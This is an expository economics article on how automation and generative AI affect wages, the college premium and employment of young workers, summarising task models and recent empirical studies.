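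Automation begins with tasks of intermediate complexity when two conditions hold. Among the simplest tasks, machines' productivity must improve faster with complexity than that of the least skilled workers. Among the most complex tasks, the most skilled workers' productivity must improve faster with complexity than that of machines. A fall in the cost of capital then extends automation to both simpler and more complex tasks, pushing workers towards the two extremes and polarising jobs and wages. If only the first condition fails, automation starts with the simplest tasks, and the least skilled workers lose most from the start.

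The average wage always rises in this model, but by very little in the early stages:

rise in average wage = [α/(1 − α)] × fall in the cost of capital

α is capital's share of output. If machines and software account for 2 percent of output, a 10 percent fall in their cost raises the average wage by only 0.2 percent. At 16 percent, which is about the American share in 1980, it raises the average wage by 1.9 percent. Displaced workers are therefore most likely to lose real income when automation is new, before there are many automated tasks for cheaper capital to improve. The result depends on competitive markets and on capital whose cost doesn't rise as firms buy more of it.

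### Who is exposed when machines get cheaper

What happens next depends on the kind of work machines are relatively good at. In this example, the machine's price for a clerk's work is the same in both columns, and only the other two differ:

| Worker | Hourly pay | Machine's cost if it is better at simple work | Machine's cost if it is better at complex work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | $10 | $15 | $40 |
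| Clerk | $20 | $12 | $12 |
| Engineer | $45 | $450 | $90 |

At these prices, firms replace only the clerk in either case. Suppose machines become 60 percent cheaper and wages stay the same. The machine that is better at simple work then costs $6 for the cleaner's tasks and $180 for the engineer's, so firms replace the cleaner next. The other machine costs $16 for the cleaner's tasks and $36 for the engineer's, so firms replace the engineer next. Two economies can therefore go through the same period of polarisation and then move in opposite directions. Acemoglu and Loebbing also describe an intermediate case in which machines never take over the simplest or the most complex tasks.

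Under the estimates that best fit the data from 1980 to 2016, the United States is on the path that leads to cleaners. That conclusion is based on the machines of that period, when the real cost of equipment and software fell by 79 percent.

More education can also bring the switch forward, because it makes low-skill workers scarce. Wage gaps then widen in the lower part of the distribution and narrow in the upper part, although the lowest-paid still earn more than before. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite a study by Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, which found that American farmers used machines to replace the roughly half a million Mexican farmworkers they lost when the Bracero programme, which had brought them in, ended.

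A higher minimum wage has a similar effect. In the fitted model, raising the minimum from $10.35 an hour, the average across states in 2022, to $16.10 increases pay at the bottom by up to 10 percent, lowers it at the top by up to 5 percent, and reduces employment by about 10 percent. The job losses result partly from assuming competitive markets, in which firms never hire anyone whose output is worth less than the minimum. If employers pay workers less than their output is worth, as Bivens and Zipperer argue, a higher minimum could raise pay with fewer job losses.

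The fitted model implies that cheaper capital raised the median wage by about 30 log points between 1980 and 2016, while Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's effect on the median was near zero. Acemoglu and Loebbing think the difference arises because cheaper capital also improves machines at tasks they already do, which helps workers without displacing anyone. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate only the effect of machines spreading to new tasks.

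The model's simulation of artificial intelligence depends on this distinction. Acemoglu and Loebbing assume that AI makes capital better at tasks it has not yet taken over and adds little in those it has. They set the total gain in output equal to that from a further 79 percent fall in the cost of capital. In the simulation, wages at the bottom end up lower, and wages at the top higher, than after a general fall in the cost of capital, because automation reaches further into low-paid work.

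In a September 2026 interview, Loebbing called this simulation more speculative than the others. It still assumes that machines are weakest at the most complex work, which fits the equipment and software of 1980 to 2016. If AI is better at engineers' work than at cleaners' work, the same model predicts that engineers will be replaced first.

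## The 2020s: a flat college premium, narrower inequality and AI

The American college premium stopped rising several years before generative AI could have been a cause. Katz told central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2025 that the plateau began in about 2015. Overall wage inequality has narrowed a little since then, though it is still high by historical standards.

Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. The other main source of growth since 1980, which the two-skill model leaves out, was widening gaps among graduates, including the rise of the top 1 percent.

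The college premium has fallen since 2022. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín compared the hourly pay of workers with at least a bachelor's degree and workers without one. Their abstract, reproduced in the economics blog post *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), puts the premium at 62.6 log points in 2022 and 57.5 in 2026. That is a fall from 87 to 78 percent, which returns the premium to its mid-1990s level, according to *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (The College Investor, 2026), an article on a personal-finance site. After inflation, graduates' pay fell by about 2 percent over those four years, the first such drop in data going back to 1979, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 percent.

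Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín conclude that relative demand for graduates fell, which had not happened for several years in a row since 1914. The premium fell by about 1.3 log points a year. If σ is 1.6, the supply of graduates relative to other workers would have had to grow by more than 2 percent a year to cause this by itself, and a higher σ would require faster growth. But the calculation assumes a competitive market, so it also treats anything else that raised low pay, such as a higher minimum wage, as a fall in demand for graduates.

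### What Katz would keep

Katz still thinks the race between education and technology describes American wages well from the nineteenth century until about 2015. He attributes three-quarters of the difference between the decades after 1980 and the four decades before to slower growth in the supply of graduates, and a quarter to faster growth in demand.

For the present century, Katz would add the way employers bundle tasks into occupations, the spread of remote work, and the difference between ordinary computing and AI. He tentatively suggests that remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation may explain why the college premium has fallen so far below the model's prediction since the pandemic. About 40 percent of college-educated workers still work remotely, compared with under 10 percent of those with a high-school education. If graduates value working from home, they may accept smaller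 raises, so their measured premium could fall even though their jobs are as attractive as before.

A commentary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET, 2025) argues that the theory was wrong from the start. Given that the premium has barely risen since 2000, the model implies either an unseen glut of graduates or an unseen slowdown in technology, and the commentary finds no good evidence of either. The plateau is a failed prediction. But there is some evidence that demand for skill has grown more slowly, and the model's account of earlier decades, when the supply of graduates changed a lot, does not depend on what happened after 2000.

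### Weaker demand for graduates

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that demand for cognitive work weakened after 2000. O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026), in *Working in an Immaterial World*, summarise the argument as a boom and bust, in which firms need many skilled people while they build up a new technology and fewer once it is in place. Investment in information technology fell after 2000, and graduates then competed with less educated workers for lower-level jobs.

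Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, reach a similar conclusion from texts that describe new technologies and the skills they require. New technologies need a lot of skill at first and less as they age. Invention sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s, so the average technology in use got older. In their model, this produces a 32 percent rise in the college premium that begins to reverse in the 2010s. The model also fits the fact that the premium rose among young workers before older ones. Data in NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* support this account. Occupations that arose from new technology between 2000 and 2018 pay about 9 percent extra, those from 1980 to 2000 about 3.5 percent extra, and those from the 1970s almost nothing extra.

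In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) weighed the effects of demand and supply on the premium. They extended Card and Lemieux's model, in which workers of different ages are imperfect substitutes, to 16 groups defined by age and sex, and fitted it to weekly earnings from 1961 to 2023. The split by sex matters because by 2023 the supply of college-educated women was almost 50 percent larger than that of high-school-educated women. They found that rising supply held the premium down somewhat, but that it stagnated mainly because skill-biased technical change slowed and σ rose.

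A higher σ holds the premium down while college labour is scarcer than high-school labour, because it reduces the extra pay that scarcity brings. It does this even though it also makes each additional graduate reduce the premium by less. If there is half as much college labour as high-school labour, the supply term in the equation, −(1/σ) ln(H/L), adds 46 log points to the premium when σ is 1.5 but only 23 when σ is 3. The effect disappears when the two supplies are equal, which happened around 2018, so a rising σ explains the 2000s better than the 2020s.

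### Weaker cohorts

Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, model how pay affects people's decisions about whether to go to college and how much to learn at work. They fit the model to Census data on full-time men from 1940 to 2020 and find that the relative price of graduate labour hardly changed. Most of the movement in the premium came from changes in how much skill workers supplied, and recent generations start work with less skill and learn more slowly.

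This alone does not explain the plateau. Since the 2000s, the skill of graduates has stagnated while that of other workers has declined, so the relative skill of graduates has still risen. In the model, people respond to a high premium by going to college, and the extra supply lowers it. Without these responses, graduates in 2020 would have earned 3 to 3.5 times as much as other workers instead of 1.9 times. Fonseca and colleagues infer skill from wages, as Bowlus and colleagues did, but they estimate a σ of about 2, well below the earlier study's, which they put at around 4. Changes in skill probably matter, but these two careful studies disagree about σ, the main parameter in the model.

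### A tight labour market

David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew argued in 2023 that competition for workers after the pandemic raised low pay. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports that the gains were concentrated among people who changed jobs, which fits with employers having some monopsony power. A warehouse that pays $14 an hour for work worth $17 has to raise its offer when several firms nearby are hiring, even though the work is worth no more. The college premium then narrows without any change in technology.

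Bengali and colleagues found that the college premium rose slightly after the pandemic. They used weekly pay calculated from annual earnings, while Autor, Dube and McGrew used hourly pay from the monthly survey, and the two studies adjusted differently for workers' characteristics. Bengali and colleagues' data end in 2023, so they do not cover most of the fall that Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín measured.

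A tight labour market is a less convincing explanation for the later years. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Workers without degrees have kept gaining on graduates even as jobs became harder to find. Data from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm, suggest that the compression may have ended. In December 2025 it found that salaries in new job openings had grown since January 2023 by over 30 percent at the top quartile but only about 10 percent at the bottom. Openings paying $30,000 or less had halved over the same period, however, so much of this difference may reflect a change in the mix of jobs advertised.

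### The same decline in other countries

O'Mahony and colleagues studied industries in the United States, the United Kingdom and six EU countries from 1995 to 2019. The graduate premium began to fall in most of these countries and industries in the early 2000s, and fell faster after 2005. They attribute this mainly to the growing supply of graduates. Computers and communications equipment still raised relative demand for graduates, but no longer by enough to offset the growth in supply.

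Bengali and colleagues, by contrast, found that demand was the main cause in the United States. Both findings could be right, because the supply of graduates may have grown faster in Europe. The studies may also divide the same change differently, since a model that measures technology by investment in computers will attribute less to demand than one that allows the trend in demand to change. In either case, a decline that began in several countries twenty years ago cannot be mainly due to generative AI, which became widely available only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

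### Work whose rules nobody wrote down

Under the routine-task account of 2003, writing, diagnosis and legal argument were hard to automate because nobody could spell out the rules. Katz notes that machine learning removes the need to spell them out, because the system infers them from examples. Nobody has to define a good reply to an angry customer if the system has been trained on millions of replies. AI can therefore write emails, analyse data and prepare presentations, all of which counted as non-routine tasks in 2003.

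The three models imply different things about AI and wages:

| Model | How AI enters | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Two-skill model | It changes the productivity of graduates relative to other workers | The premium rises or falls, but better technology lowers nobody's real wage if σ is above 1 |
| Routine-task account | It is a cheaper computer | Pay falls in routine work and rises in non-routine work |
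| General task model | Machines take over a new set of tasks | The group that did those tasks loses relative to others, and its real wage depends on how much the machines save |

In the two-skill model, AI could reduce the college premium by helping less educated workers more than graduates. But in that model, graduates' real pay could fall only if their supply grew faster than that of other workers. The routine-task account, applied literally, predicts that lawyers and programmers will gain from AI, but that will be wrong wherever AI does their work in their place.

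In the general task model, graduates can lose from AI. In the earlier example of 30 low-skill, 50 middle-skill and 20 high-skill workers, the high-skill group did the top 30 percent of tasks and earned 1.5 times as much as the middle group. If AI took over the tasks from 0.8 to 0.9, a tenth of the total, and nobody changed tasks, the two groups would earn the same. High-skill workers would then take some tasks from the middle group, and with the same comparative advantages as before, they would end up earning about 1.15 times as much. The middle group would also lose slightly relative to the low-skill group, although AI took over none of the middle group's tasks.

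Because of this flexibility, the model predicts nothing until someone specifies which tasks AI takes over, and even that may not be enough. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on whether the automated tasks required more or less expertise than the remaining ones. If software takes over an accountant's data entry, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay rises and fewer people can do the job. If it takes over the tax advice, more people can do the remaining work and pay falls.

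### Exposure, use and effects

Research on AI and jobs measures exposure, use and effects, which are easy to confuse. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues created the most widely used score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. Use is what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, counts the questions people put to the company's model, Claude, about each kind of task. An effect is a change in jobs or pay caused by AI. An occupation can be highly exposed even if few of its employers use AI, and employers can use AI heavily without changing anyone's pay.

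The average graduate worked in an occupation with an AI exposure score of 0.473 in 2022, compared with 0.302 for other workers. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found that wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations after 2022, so that by 2026 full exposure was associated with 8.6 log points less pay than no exposure. Multiplying this by the exposure gap of 0.171 gives 1.5 log points, or just under 30 percent of the fall in the college premium. That is an upper limit on AI's effect if other things also slowed pay growth in exposed jobs, and the three economists call their results non-causal. A writer at Marginal Revolution doubts that AI is behind the change at all.

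The college premium stopped rising long before 2022, so its path over time cannot show the effect of AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of AI and the returns to schooling and experience, therefore compares workers with different exposure to AI and runs the same test on years before 2022 as a check. Most of the stronger studies do something similar.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracked the number of workers in each age group.

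They found no widespread loss of jobs overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed group is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (89 is 19 percent less than 110), up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Workers over 35 show no comparable gap. The cause was less hiring, since young people in exposed jobs did not leave more often than others.

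Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic index, which separates questions that hand a task over to Claude from those that use it as an aid. Among the youngest workers, employment fell about 10 percent more in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Use as an aid made no significant difference to their employment, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. The fall among the youngest workers was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. This is better evidence than exposure alone, because it connects the losses to how people use AI.

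The largest doubt is about education, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and anything else that hurt young graduates would produce the same pattern. In regressions that compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9, and in a sample of firms that starts in 2021 it falls to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the control may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. Among occupations that employ few graduates, the more exposed ones still did worse.

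*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another doubt, about timing. In the payroll data, exposed jobs for young workers grew by about 13 points more than others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30 points, leaving them about 17 below where they started. The early gain was gone by late 2022, so a return to normal does not explain the decline since then.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, who are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, which is not statistically different from zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much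 faster.

### Unemployed, or working for less

Other American studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

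*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared new graduates by subject. Those from the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Such moves do not raise unemployment, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is still employed. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), a September analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

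The losses extend beyond graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that unemployment among graduates rose by 0.55 percentage points in more exposed occupations, but that the decline in employment was among young workers without a degree. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 37 percent of workers have no bachelor's degree, and many of them do office support work. If AI mainly displaces these workers, it could raise the college premium, even though graduates are more exposed on average.

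There is less sign of an effect outside the United States. Katz cites a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found little impact of large language models on wages or hours in Denmark.

### Where pay has moved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted by hiring fewer people and hardly changed base pay. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It used a government survey of pay by occupation and industry to compare occupations within the same knowledge-intensive industry, such as finance or professional services, before and after ChatGPT. By 2025, median pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9 percent relative to one at the 10th, with no detectable difference in employment.

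In Revelio's data on job postings and online profiles, the same difference in exposure was associated with 8.7 percent lower advertised pay and 10.8 percent lower starting pay by 2026. Pay fell by about 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones, with no significant fall for senior ones. Pay also fell for older people in junior positions, so seniority seems to matter more than age. The results held when Azar and colleagues accounted for remote work.

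Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and young workers' starting pay, which suggests that the small change in the payroll data is not just a delay in adjusting the pay of existing staff. Revelio estimates most starting salaries from several sources, including the job's title and location, whereas ADP records what firms paid. But base pay leaves out bonuses, and ADP's clients differ from other firms. Whether AI has reduced pay, jobs or both is still disputed.

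Azar and colleagues also found that the rate at which people in exposed jobs moved to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its previous level. Those who stayed responded less to differences in pay between firms. Exposed workers may therefore have fewer good alternatives, which would add to employers' monopsony power, a harm from AI that the competitive task models leave out.

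### Novices who gain and novices who lose

These losses among junior workers seem to conflict with experiments in which AI helped the weakest performers most. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap between workers in the same job, and three found that it widened it. But the same tools that help novices may also let experts work without them, and experiments do not capture this because they hold the job and the workforce fixed.

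Benzell and Myers show that even the narrowing of output gaps within a job need not last. Suppose a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at two tasks. A strong worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks and produces 4, while a weak one has a skill of 1 at both and produces 1. A tool that does the first task at level 4 doubles the weak worker's output and leaves the strong one's unchanged, so the gap falls from 3 to 2. If the tool reaches level 16, both workers use it, and they produce 8 and 4. The gap is now 4, wider than at the start, but the ratio of their outputs has fallen from 4 to 2. Whether inequality rose therefore depends on the measure, and economists usually measure wage inequality with ratios.

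The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. If the better worker is weak at the task that AI takes over, that worker gains more. For example, a barrister who is excellent in court but poor at paperwork gains more from a drafting tool than a colleague who is mediocre at both.

### A model of AI's effect on wages

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, try to predict what happens once workers can change jobs and learn new skills. Their model describes each task by

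output = ℓ × γ × f(h, r) + φ × k

Here ℓ is the share of a worker's time spent on the task, γ is how productive people are at it, and f measures how well the worker's skills h match the skills r that the task requires. The last term covers machines, where k is the work they do and φ is their productivity. AI can raise γ, let machines do the task, or lower r. Althoff and Reichardt call this last change simplification. Suppose f is 1 for a lawyer drafting a contract and 0.4 for a paralegal. If a tool simplifies the task so that the paralegal's f rises to 0.8, the lawyer's advantage falls from 2.5 times to 1.25 times.

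They estimated the model on the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979, and used large language models to judge how AI might change each task. In their moderate scenario, the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile wage falls by 24 percent, for example from 5 to 3.8, and average wages rise by 28 percent. Nearly all the narrowing comes from simplification, while most of the rise in average wages comes from automation and higher productivity. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold up better, so law and philosophy graduates lose ground to engineers.

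Autor and Thompson argue that an occupation can gain workers while its relative pay falls. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most, because more people can compete for simpler work.

This forecast relies on estimates of exposure, so it is not evidence of what AI has done. It also fits the recent data only in part. Simplification would lower the college premium, but the fall in junior pay and hiring is unexpected for a technology that mainly helps the less skilled. Part of the mismatch may arise because less skilled workers have been slower to use AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include adoption costs, the ratio still falls by 15 percent, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.
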